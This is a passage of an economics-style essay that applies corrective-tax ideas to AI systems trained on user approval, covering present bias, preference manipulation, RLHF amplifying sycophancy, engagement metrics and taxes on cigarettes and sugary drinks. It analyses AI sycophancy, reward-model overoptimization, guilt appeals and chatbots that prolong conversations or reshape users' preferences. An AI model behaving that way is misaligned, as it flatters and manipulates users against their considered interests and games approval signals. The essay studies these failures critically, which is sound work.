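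An observer also cannot tell from inconsistent choices which self is right. Whitman points out that a planner could make the choices consistent in more than one way. The late-night user gets 8 units of benefit tonight and 10 units of harm tomorrow, and her β is 0.75. If a planner sets β to 1, she goes to bed as she intended. But the planner could also make her keep to her plan by applying the extra discount to every step into the future, instead of only once. In the afternoon she would then weigh tonight's benefit at 6 and tomorrow's harm at about 5.6, so she would plan to stay up, and at eleven she would do so.

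Most economists who write about such cases favor the plan a person made in advance, because people often judge better ahead of time. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, doubts that they always do. For example, someone could commit today to climbing Everest without oxygen next year just to boast about it at a party tonight.

A better reason to side with the plan is that many people side with it themselves. Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, whose case for higher cigarette taxes Whitman criticizes, starts from evidence that smokers look for devices to help them quit. Anyone who helps a smoker at her request has not decided for her which self matters. Whitman notes that people also bind themselves to indulgence, for example by choosing a luxury over cash as a lottery prize. A request for help is therefore good evidence about the person who makes it, but it says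 little about smokers who never asked.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more general method that begins by respecting every choice. They describe a choice as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is any circumstance that may sway the person but doesn't matter to the planner's evaluation, such as the timing of the choice or the default. Roughly, x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x under some circumstances and y under others, the method does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel agree with Whitman that choices alone cannot settle a conflict between earlier and later selves.

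To go further, a planner has to drop some choices from the "welfare-relevant domain", the set of choices that the planner takes as guidance. The planner needs an independent reason to do this, such as evidence that the person was confused or manipulated. Rasmusen quotes their example of American visitors to London, who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Nobody concludes that the visitors wanted to be hit, because they were trying to cross safely and looked left out of habit.

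Suppose the late-night user plans in the afternoon to stop at eleven and then stays on. If both choices count, the method doesn't settle which is better for her. But if the app used a guilt appeal to keep her there, like those De Freitas and colleagues recorded, we have an independent reason to disregard her choice at eleven, and only her plan counts. Because the method will often leave the question unsettled, it is weak support for taxing everyone. It is more useful as a check on planners who would call any choice they dislike a mistake.

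### Bargains within one person

Whitman also argues that people solve much of the problem by bargaining with themselves. In one mechanism, which he takes from the psychologist George Ainslie, a dieter who expects one lapse to lead to many weighs the pleasure of a single cake against the loss of the whole diet, and so may resist the cake. Other bargains give each self part of what it wants. For example, a gambler who sets aside a fixed fund limits his losses and can play without guilt.

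A tax can upset these bargains. Suppose eating a Twinkie is worth $5 to the present self and does $4 of harm to the future self. The snack is worth eating, and the future self would not pay enough to prevent it. A tax of $1.50 reduces the present self's gain to $3.50. The future self can now offer $3.75 for abstaining, perhaps as some other treat, and the present self will accept, so a snack worth $1 more than the harm it does goes uneaten. Whitman concedes that the case for a tax is stronger when people cannot strike such bargains.

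There are good reasons to think that people often cannot correct harm to themselves on their own. According to Gruber and Köszegi, smokers underestimate how hard it will be to quit, and people who make this mistake seldom set themselves strict rules. The future self is also in a weaker position than the airport's neighbours because, as Rasmusen points out, the two selves never meet, so tomorrow's self cannot pay tonight's self to stop. Rasmusen treats this as a missing market and asks what would happen if a government supplied it.

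In his model, a person receives the same income in each of three periods and cannot borrow. In the middle period she can smoke, which is worth 1 to her at the time and costs her α in the last period. Suppose the government bans smoking, pays her a sum in the middle period, and recovers it with interest in the last. The last self is willing to pay up to α, which is worth α / (1 + r) one period earlier at an interest rate of r. The middle self needs at least 1 to make up for not smoking. Both can therefore gain if

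α > 1 + r

If the interest rate is 10% and α is 1.5, the government could charge the last self 1.3, which pays for about 1.18 in the middle period. The middle self gains 0.18 and the last self gains 0.2. The earliest self is also better off if she cares about the other two. This directly answers Whitman's objection about taking sides, because every self would agree to the arrangement. The argument works even without present bias.

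However, the result depends heavily on the ban on borrowing. If the person is already saving, she has decided that she would rather leave her last dollar to her later self, so a payment taken from that self does not reward her. There is then no argument for a smoking ban unless she is present-biased, and even then only for a narrow range of harms. If she has borrowed heavily, her later self has nothing left to pay with. And if the government bans smoking without making the payment, as an ordinary ban would, the middle self may lose. In Rasmusen's model, helping one self need not hurt another, but few real policies would meet the model's conditions.

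### Who writes the rules

Even if some correction would help, Whitman doubts that governments would find it. To set a tax on fatty food, officials would need to know the right balance between present and future, which he thinks does not exist. They would need to know how far people's private bargains had already dealt with the problem, and how the tax would change those bargains. Laboratory choices between sums of money are little guide to this, because the rules people actually follow often depend on circumstances such as being on holiday or in a bar. Officials would also need an incentive to get the answer right.

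Levmore (2014), in *Internality Regulation Through Public Choice*, examines who lobbies for rules that protect people from harming themselves. He argues that people who fear their own future smoking use the government as an intermediary. They can throw away their cigarettes when their resolve is strong, but they cannot buy "anti-cigarettes" to protect themselves when it weakens. Because they are too disorganised to win alone, they ally with non-smokers who expect to save on health costs or benefit from the tax revenue. Secondhand smoke helped these coalitions because people who feared similar rules about alcohol could support a smoking ban as protection for others.

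Mill's objection is weaker against a law that people seek for themselves. But a smoking law also binds smokers who do not expect to quit, and Levmore thinks they are by far the larger group. He also warns that the coalitions behind such laws need not produce efficient rules. When taxpayers in general bear the costs, as with enforcing drug laws, the government may intervene too much.

Levmore expects less regulation of obesity. Weight is easy to check, so someone who wants to lose it can sign a private contract to pay a penalty for missing a target. Taxes on food would also burden people who have no problem with their weight. Time spent on a chatbot is also easy to check, because the app can record it. A user who wants a limit may therefore not need the government's help, if the company offers one and she does not open a different app.

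In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) shares many of these worries but still defends intervention. In his view, present bias and similar errors are "behavioral market failures" that can justify government action even when nobody else is harmed. Because people differ and officials make mistakes, he thinks the response should usually be a warning, a disclosure or a default that people can change. He allows for stronger measures, including mandates, if their benefits exceed their costs.

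Sunstein also argues that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, and the arrangement affects what people eat. A chatbot company has to set some default for when conversations end. A default that the user can easily change does not force her, so it is compatible with Mill's rule about compulsion. This argument is a good defence of mild measures, but it does not extend to the mandates that Sunstein is also willing to consider.

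### When the system changes the preference

The dispute so far has been about which of a person's existing preferences to follow, but a conversation can also give someone new ones. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without having wanted or expected to, and who felt "emotionally hijacked". Another user might have become just as attached and been grateful for it, but it is unclear whether that gratitude would show that the user had not been harmed.

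*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a similar problem. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. This could be an ordinary lapse of self-control. But suppose the assistant has been soothing her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than encouragement to eat well. Alice now eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her when she made the original request.

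If only the later preference counts, any change that the person comes to endorse is acceptable. In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores 100. Converting him therefore has a positive total score from the third exposure onward, or from the first if every exposure is scored by his final preferences.

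Relying on the earlier preference avoids this problem but can prevent people from changing for the better. A therapy chatbot that served only Charlie's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns because he once endorsed them. Relying on earlier preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

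Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every set of preferences a person could come to have. They compared eight rules for such situations and found weaknesses in all of them.

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Excuses any influence that the person comes to endorse |
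| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or pursue goals the person now hates |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on AI help in improving them |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves little beyond doing nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring later effects | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| One privileged set | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
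| Every set the person could come to have | Often leaves nothing but inaction |

The last rule is the most cautious. It requires that, for every possible state of mind θ,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀)

Here π is the AI's course of action, π₀ is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected value of each, judged by the person's preferences in state θ. Like Rasmusen's arrangement, the rule requires that no self be left worse off, but it includes no payment to win over a self who objects. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the rule. The rule also counts every version of Bob that the AI could produce, so a more persuasive system might have to satisfy more possible Bobs.

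Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics cannot identify the right rule. Suppose the AI had introduced Bob to opera, which he disliked at first and came to love. The scores could be the same, yet few people would object.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that there is often no uninfluenced preference to return to. People judge the same medical treatment differently depending on whether they hear its survival rate or its death rate. They also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that changes are well informed, free of manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. These conditions could explain why opera seems different from conspiracy theories. But a persuasive system might also produce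 the endorsement, so the safeguard depends mostly on the tests for information and manipulation.

Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can satisfy wants it helped to create, so people's choice to use it is not always independent evidence that it is good for them. Ruan would instead ask whether people are more able to flourish than they would have been without the system, based on things such as their health, agency and relationships. This test avoids relying on a preference that the system has altered. But someone then has to decide what flourishing is, and Mill's rule was meant to stop people from imposing such judgements on others.

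### What this means for an AI assistant

To train an assistant to refuse to write the false accusation, a developer needs a way to recognise such requests and some view of the neighbour's rights, but no theory of what is truly good for the user. The neighbour's claim is the same whether or not the user would be glad of the letter tomorrow, and whether or not earlier conversations made the user angrier.

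Making the assistant end a late-night conversation is harder to justify, because the developer has to decide that the user's present wish is a mistake. The same rule would also cut off someone who had happily chosen to stay up late on a Friday. It is easier to justify if the user asked in advance to be stopped at eleven, but like Alice, she may later ask the assistant to ignore that request, and she may have good reasons. As a compromise, the assistant could remind her of the limit and make her wait ten minutes before lifting it.

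A developer can also protect her by training the assistant not to use guilt appeals when she tries to leave. The developer must still judge where persuasion becomes manipulation, but this restricts the company's conduct instead of hers, so she can still talk until three.

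## What a system learns from approval, in theory

Training on approval makes high-scoring replies more common, so anything that tends to come with a high score becomes more common too. That could be good advice, flattery, or harm to someone outside the conversation. A little algebra shows which of these to expect.

### Approval as welfare plus bias

Suppose a chatbot could give many different replies to the same message. For each reply, let w be its value to the user by her considered preferences, and let b be the amount by which her approval overstates that value. Her approval is then

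a = w + b

The bias b corresponds to the buyer's mistake in the corrective-tax formula. For example, a reply that flatters a bad business plan may have a negative w and a large positive b. Let h be the harm a reply does to a third party, such as the neighbour accused in the letter. The equation does not include h, because the third party has no say in how the user rates the reply.

Now suppose the developer selects replies that users approve of more. If all these quantities are jointly normal, meaning roughly that they follow bell curves and have straight-line relationships with each other, the average of any quantity x changes by

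change in x = [Cov(x, a) / Var(a)] × change in a

The variance, Var(a), measures how much approval differs between replies. The covariance, Cov(x, a), is positive if x tends to be high in the replies that users approve of, negative if x tends to be low in them, and zero if neither is true.

For bias, Cov(b, a) equals Var(b) + Cov(w, b). The first term is always positive because bias is part of the signal, so bias normally rises. It falls only if the replies users overrate are so bad for them that the second term outweighs the first. For third-party harm, Cov(h, a) equals Cov(h, w) + Cov(h, b), and neither term has to be positive. Third-party harm rises only if it goes along with something users approve of, and it falls if users dislike replies that hurt other people.

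For a first case, let Var(w) = 4 and Var(b) = 1, with no covariance between them, and let Cov(h, a) = 0.5. Var(a) is then 5. If training raises average approval by 2, the user's welfare rises by 4/5 of that, or 1.6, and bias rises by 0.4. Harm rises by 0.2 for each person affected, but the developer sees the same rise in approval however many people that is. With one affected outsider, the user's gain is much larger than the harm. With eight, the two are equal, and with ten, the harm is 2, which is more than her gain.

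In a second case, suppose Var(w) = 1, Var(b) = 4 and Cov(w, b) = −1.5, so users tend to overrate the worse replies. Var(a) is then 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. When approval rises by 2, bias rises by 2.5 and welfare falls by 0.5, so the chatbot pleases the user more but leaves them worse off. Welfare falls whenever Cov(w, b) is below −Var(w), which is possible only if bias varies more than welfare does.

Bias reduces the user's gain even in the first case. If the developer could observe w and select on it just as strictly, the user's welfare would rise by about 1.8 instead of 1.6. In the second case, it would rise by about 1.4 instead of falling.

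These two cases are illustrations with invented numbers. They assume that the quantities are jointly normal, that welfare and harm are measured on the same scale, that every affected outsider suffers equally, and that training leaves users' preferences unchanged. A real developer would not know any of the covariances.

### How far the rule holds

The rule does not depend entirely on bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard kind of training, in which the developer rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal version, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

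new probability ∝ old probability × eᵏʳ

Here r is the reply's score from the preference model, and k is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. When k is small, the average of any behaviour changes by roughly k times its covariance with the score, whatever the shape of the distributions. When the quantities are jointly normal, the formula is exact for any k, and the two cases above correspond to k = 0.4 and k = 1.

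For behaviour that a reply either shows or does not, such as agreeing with a false belief, the approximate change is

k × p × (1 − p) × (average score with the behaviour − average score without it)

where p is how often the original model behaves that way. Suppose agreeing replies score one point higher on average and k is 0.1. If the model already agrees half the time, the rate rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If it agrees 1% of the time, the rate rises only to about 1.1%. By the same arithmetic, light training on approval should add few false accusations to a model that almost always refuses to write them, even if users love the ones it does write.

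The results of harder training are less predictable because they depend more on replies with extreme scores than on average scores. Shapira and colleagues show that such training can make agreement more common even when agreeing replies score worse on average, if a few of them score very high.

Large errors can also make selection on a measure harm the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, stricter selection always helps the goal a little. If the error follows a power law, in which huge errors are rare but not negligible, and has a heavier tail than the goal, very strict selection picks out the errors and can harm the goal. They estimate that selecting less than the top 14% can become counterproductive even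 when the measure has a 0.99 correlation with the goal. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the effect depends on how the error relates to the goal as well as on the size of the error's tail.

Experiments suggest that real preference models do not stay within the mild case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proves that if errors are independent and normally distributed, a gain in the measured score divides between true quality and error in proportion to their variances, as in the first case above. True quality should then never fall as the measured score rises, but in the paper's experiments it eventually did, probably because training produced replies unlike any the preference model had learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a preference model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

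The claim that third-party harm rises only when it goes along with approval also needs a qualification. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a system with limited resources whose objective leaves out some of the things people care about. In one example, a recommender has four aims: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the developer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, and nothing can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two. The rewarded part rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to about 14.1.

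At first, such a system may find improvements that do not harm the community. Once it has used those up, every further gain has to come from sacrificing something the objective omits, so harm and approval become linked even if they were not at the start. This is a serious concern for feeds, where one post takes the place of another. It is less clearly a concern for a chatbot that writes someone a recipe, because a tastier recipe takes nothing from the neighbours.

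### Whose approval the developer uses

The size of the bias depends on who gives the approval, when they give it and what they are asked to judge. A paid rater usually compares single answers to a question from a user she doesn't know. The later effects of the answer fall on the user, so present bias hardly affects her, but she also never learns whether the advice worked. She may still prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this is because an agreeing answer can seem more supportive, and because a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the agreeing answer is correct.

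The second reason should apply most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this produces more sycophantic systems. If they are right, training on thumbs-up ratings carries this risk, because the people who give them are always judging replies to their own messages.

Training on a slight preference for flattery can make a system flatter less, because preference models also learn from how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of eleven replies, one an honest correction and ten flattering. Raters prefer nine of the flattering replies to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose flattery in 54% of the comparisons. Yet under the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores,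 the flattering replies score about 0.1 lower on average than the correction, so light training would make flattery slightly less common. However, when Shapira and colleagues tested prompts that each contained a user's mistake, they found higher average scores for agreement on roughly 30–40% of them.

One clear advantage of paid raters is that developers can tell them what to look for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a process in which people rank outputs by a criterion that the developer chooses, such as whether an output is harmful. This puts third-party harm into the signal. If raters subtract c points for each unit of harm, approval becomes w + b − c·h, and the covariance between harm and approval falls by c × Var(h). In the first case, if Var(h) is 1, a deduction of 0.5 points per unit would stop harm from rising.

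Raters can only subtract harm they can see. A letter accusing a neighbour of theft reads the same whether or not he stole anything, unless the user has admitted the truth in the conversation. Raters may also disagree with the people affected about what counts as harm. Coyne distinguishes three roles developers may give raters: extending the developer's own judgements to new cases, providing evidence about facts or community standards, or acting as representatives with some authority to decide how the system should behave. A developer who wants representatives should hire a cross-section of the public, whereas one who wants evidence about medical harm should hire people who know medicine. None of these roles gives a say to the particular person a reply will hurt.

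Instructions don't reliably remove bias either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examined preferences generated by Gemma, a Google model, under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A preference model fitted to them still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this preference model scored named behaviours separately, the researchers could spot this and penalise sycophancy.

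Users' ratings may still be better evidence of their welfare than their choices. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) model each item on a platform as having some enrichment, which is its lasting value to the user, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both qualities affect choices and ratings, but they assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating because they have had time to reflect.

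Suppose a documentary scores 10 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, while a reality show scores 4 and 9. When choosing what to watch, a user gives enrichment 40% of the weight and temptation 60%. The documentary's total is then 5.2 and the show's is 7, so she watches the show. If she gives enrichment 80% of the weight when rating, she rates the documentary 8.4 and the show 5. A developer who knew both sets of weights could calculate each item's enrichment exactly from her choice scores and ratings. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and the method depends on the assumption that ratings are more thoughtful than choices.

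That assumption is plausible when someone rates a film they finished yesterday, but less plausible when a user in the middle of a quarrel gives a thumbs-up seconds after a chatbot has told him he is right.

Anwar and colleagues also warn against simply offering people what is best for them. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. What helps a user depends on what she would otherwise do. Someone who would spend the evening scrolling through bad news may benefit from a tempting film that is moderately worthwhile. A student avoiding exam preparation may be best off with no recommendation.

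### Time spent and return visits

Session length is a particularly unreliable signal. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The platform is like a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl that a guest has emptied. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad, but a guest who has finished the potato chips may want more or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

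Each user in the model has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and system 2's preferences are the ones that count. After each item in a feed, there is a probability p that system 1 carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 still wants more after each item with probability q. Each item is worth v on average until system 2 has had enough and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would always have been worth W elsewhere. The user's expected welfare S and session length T are

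S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers the items she keeps consuming after that. If S would be negative, she does not visit.

Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness, she consumes 5 items on average and her welfare is 3. If p rises to 0.5, she consumes 6 items and her welfare falls to 2. At 0.75, she consumes 8 and gets no net benefit. If p rises further, she stops visiting. A platform that increased moreishness step by step would see her sessions grow longer until she suddenly left.

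The platform could also have lengthened her sessions from 5 items to 6 by offering content that held her interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.83. Her welfare would then have risen from 3 to 3.6. Both changes produce the same average session length, so the platform cannot tell them apart by that measure.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or keep users interested for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot could do the same by spreading a simple answer over ten messages. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all content has similar value, so a developer would then have little reason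 to avoid training on session length.

They suggest looking at how many people use the platform as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. In their model, return visits are informative because system 2 decides whether to return and correctly predicts how the visit will go. This assumption also guarantees that, on average, visiting makes nobody worse off. But a naive user who wrongly expects to stop on time may keep returning to a chatbot that makes her worse off. Habit, which the model leaves out, would also bring her back. Return visits are therefore the least reliable evidence of benefit for people with the most serious internalities.

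| Approval signal | Bias it is likely to let in | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters compare single answers | Preference for long or agreeable answers; no knowledge of later effects | Recorded if raters have instructions to look for it and can see it |
| Users click thumbs-up | Agreement with their own views; pleasure or relief in the moment | Seldom recorded, unless the user cares about it |
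| Session length | Moreish replies; answers that take longer than they need to | Not recorded |
| Return visits | Habit; unrealistic hopes of stopping on time | Recorded only if users leave because of it |

A user who understands how the system learns could try to teach it what she wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game in which users choose a strategy and an engagement-maximising algorithm responds to it. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, but system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a tempting item would hold a user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. To make the rewarding item the better choice for the algorithm, she has to turn down the tempting one more than 60% of the time. With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

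This is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Others follow the algorithm's aims instead of changing them, so those with the strongest present bias are probably the least able to correct the system that exploits it. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort makes the task much easier. An extra click with no other benefit would be enough, since the algorithm can infer from it that the user does not want this kind of content. He applies the argument to a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations through emotional validation and delays the patient's progress. A button for this signal would let the patient object, but the people she discusses in therapy could not use it.

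### Harm that better measurement leaves in place

All of these models are about users who get less than they could from a system, and none includes anyone else the system affects. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, whatever it does to others. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

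They give two versions of a story about Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement and finds that it increases political polarisation. In the first, he is dismayed, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, he changes nothing. The system is doing what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. The harm to society is the same in both versions, but a better description of Mark's wishes would fix only the first.

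Internalities are hard to place in this scheme. If the operator is the user, a chatbot that serves her momentary wishes at the expense of her considered ones has failed at direct alignment, because it misidentifies her goals. If the operator is a company that profits from late-night use, direct alignment may be perfect. Korinek and Balwit would then call some of the harm an externality on the user, because in their view a system that manipulates consumers imposes costs on them. Under the definitions used here, it is still an internality, because the user is a party to the exchange.

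Better measurement of what users really want reduces b, but whether it also helps outsiders depends on why harm and approval go together. Suppose that in the first case, the developer removes all the bias and selects replies equally strictly. If harm was linked to approval only through bias, as when a chatbot flatters someone into sending a cruel message, harm no longer rises. If it was linked through the user's real interests, the system serves the user better, but harm rises by about 0.22 per outsider instead of 0.2.

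Korinek and Balwit therefore argue that social alignment usually needs outside intervention, such as social norms, laws or taxes. This would be unnecessary if operators cared about everyone affected as much as about themselves, but few do. They also accept that society often has no agreed goal. Under their practical standard, a system need only respect the choices on which there is broad agreement, such as saving lives, leaving room for disagreement about the rest.

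Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about how companies develop language models. Nearly every measure that companies optimise, from ratings to conversation length, tracks how satisfied one user is at a time. Companies audit for effects on groups, such as polarisation or the loss of shared facts, only afterwards, if at all. A model could please each user by confirming what that user already believes, and together these conversations could make it harder for people to agree on anything. In terms of the first case, one reply's harm to any one person might be far below 0.2, yet the total might be large because so many people are affected. The paper argues mainly from incentives here, so it gives a reason to look for such effects but does not measure them.

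"Internalities and Externalities in Preference Satisfaction" proposes that companies offer at least one mode that developers train and test for users' long-term well-being, with added constraints on harm to others. Users would choose whether to turn it on, so, like a usage limit, it would probably fail to reach naive users and do little for third parties.

The conflict is clearest in contests, where one user's gain is another's loss. Suppose two equally good applicants compete for a job worth 10 to each of them. Either can use a chatbot to improve their application, which takes time and fees worth 1. If only one uses it, that applicant has a 70% chance of getting the job and the other has a 30% chance. If both or neither use it, each has a 50% chance.

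An applicant whose rival does not use the chatbot gains 2 in expected value by using it, or 1 after the cost. If the rival does use it, the applicant still gains 1 after the cost, because the chance of success is 50% instead of 30%. Each therefore has good reason to use it and to rate it highly. When both use it, their chances are the same as if neither had, but each is 1 worse off because of the cost. Their approval accurately reflects what the chatbot did for them, so b is zero and the entire loss is an externality. Training the chatbot further to help applicants beat each other would raise approval without creating more jobs.

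Some contests are nevertheless good for other people. Better applications might help the employer choose, and competition between companies often benefits their customers. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations that develop rival AI systems, each gaining market share at the other's expense. Society generally permits this as long as the companies obey the law and consumers benefit, so Korinek and Balwit regard such a system as socially aligned even though it imposes large losses on competitors. A model trained never to cause a rival any loss would be useless for bargaining over a salary, playing chess or selling bread.

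The false accusation has no such justification, but it raises approval for much the same reason. The user wants the neighbour to lose the flat, so the letter that does the most harm also satisfies him most. If he would still be pleased a year later, there is no bias to correct, and a more accurate measure of his preferences would only make the chatbot better at getting the neighbour evicted.

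## What markets and social media show

Correcting either kind of harm in practice requires measuring it. Economists have done this for cigarettes and sugary drinks, using sales records to estimate how people respond to prices and health records to estimate part of the harm. Social media is a closer parallel to AI systems trained on approval, because a feed learns from what its users click and changes what they see next. Researchers have found both kinds of harm on social media, sometimes from the same design.

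### Cigarettes

In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a model of "rational addiction", which became the standard economic account of smoking. In their model, smokers know that each cigarette will strengthen their craving and damage their health, and they smoke because they think the pleasure is worth it. If this is right, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm to other people, which the US Congressional Research Service put at about 33 cents a pack.

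Gruber and Köszegi tested whether smokers look ahead. They recorded when American states passed cigarette tax increases and when the increases took effect, often a month or more later. Since 1989, birth records in most states have included how much the mother smokes. These records showed that smoking fell after the increases were passed but before prices rose. So smokers do look ahead, but someone with present bias can also plan for higher prices. When Gruber and Köszegi added the present-bias parameter β to Becker and Murphy's model, it still predicted the early fall. They could not distinguish the two versions with their data, although only the version with present bias justifies taxing smokers for their own good.

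They then calculated what that tax would be. Drawing on studies of how people value their lives, they put a worker's life at $6.4 million and an extra year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so each loses about $600,000 worth of life, or $30.45 a pack. (This implies about 20,000 packs in a lifetime, or a pack a day for 54 years.) If β is 0.9 from one month to the next, a smoker ignores a tenth of the harm, or $3.05 a pack. The tax can be lower than this, because a sophisticated smoker already holds back a little today to make next month easier. Their formula, simplified by setting the ordinary discount factor to 1, is

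t = (1 − β) · H · [1 − (1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

Here H is the harm per pack, d is the share of the accumulated habit that fades each month, and λ is how much each unit of accumulated habit adds to the month's smoking. If d is 0.6 and λ is 0.7, the fraction is 0.56 and the tax is $1.70.

Other values of d and λ gave taxes from $0.33 to $2.89. The lowest applies only if smoking is a strong habit that fades slowly, and people with such a habit would take a long time to adjust to a higher price. Their smoking would change 74% as much in the second six months after a tax rise as in the first. In the data, the figure was about 13%, so Gruber and Köszegi ruled out the lowest taxes and settled on at least a dollar a pack, in addition to the tax for harm to others.

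A dollar is three times the 33 cents of external harm, but the 33 cents leaves out second-hand smoke and the long-term costs of low birth weight. Adding the highest estimates for both brings the external harm to about $1.75. The dollar figure also excludes nonfatal illnesses, and it would be higher for naive smokers.

The choice of β is the most vulnerable part of the calculation, because Gruber and Köszegi based it on psychological experiments about other choices. The formula gives no extra tax if β is 1, and about $4.60 if β is 0.75, the average for non-monetary rewards in the meta-analysis by Cheung, Tymula and Wang. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that they have not proved that smokers are present-biased. But their figures show that smokers harm themselves so much that a substantial tax would be justified even if smokers ignored only a small part of that harm.

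### Sugary drinks

For sugary drinks, Allcott and colleagues tried to measure the mistake instead of borrowing a value for it. The harm to others is mostly financial. Two studies estimate the medical cost at about 1 cent per ounce consumed. Insurers and public programmes pay roughly 85% of such costs, so other people pay 0.8 to 0.9 cents per ounce. This estimate is uncertain. Some evidence suggests that employers who provide health insurance pay obese workers less, in which case those workers already bear the cost. People who die early also claim less from public pensions.

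To estimate the harm that drinkers ignore, the researchers compared people with different levels of knowledge and self-control. An earlier study that used the same approach for medicines found that doctors and pharmacists were more likely than other shoppers to buy generic rather than branded drugs. The study used their choices as a guide to what everyone would buy with the same knowledge.

Allcott and colleagues surveyed 18,000 American households whose grocery purchases the research company Nielsen was already recording. The tenth of households with the least nutrition knowledge bought more than twice as many sugary drinks as the tenth with the most. After adjusting for demographic differences and stated tastes, the researchers predicted that households would buy an average of 31 to 37% fewer sugary drinks if they had a dietitian's knowledge and perfect self-control.

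Setting a tax requires expressing this mistake in cents, as the price rise that would cut purchases by the same amount. Purchases fall by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in price, so a cut of a third corresponds to a price rise of about a quarter. The drinks cost roughly 3.6 cents an ounce, which makes that rise a little under a cent an ounce. The full estimates ranged from 0.91 to 2.14 cents an ounce.

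The best tax rate also depends on income. Overconsumption made up 37 to 48% of purchases in households earning less than $10,000 a year, compared with 27 to 32% in those earning more than $100,000. Poorer households therefore gain more from the correction, and because the researchers value a dollar more highly for poorer people, they raise the internality part of the tax by about 20%. But poorer households also pay more of the tax, which lowers the best rate by about half a cent.

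| Step | Cents per ounce |
|---|---|
| Harm to other people | 0.8 |
| Harm that drinkers ignore | + 1.0 |
| Extra weight because poorer people gain more from the correction | + 0.2 |
| Deduction because poorer people pay more of the tax | − 0.5 |
| Best tax | 1.5 |

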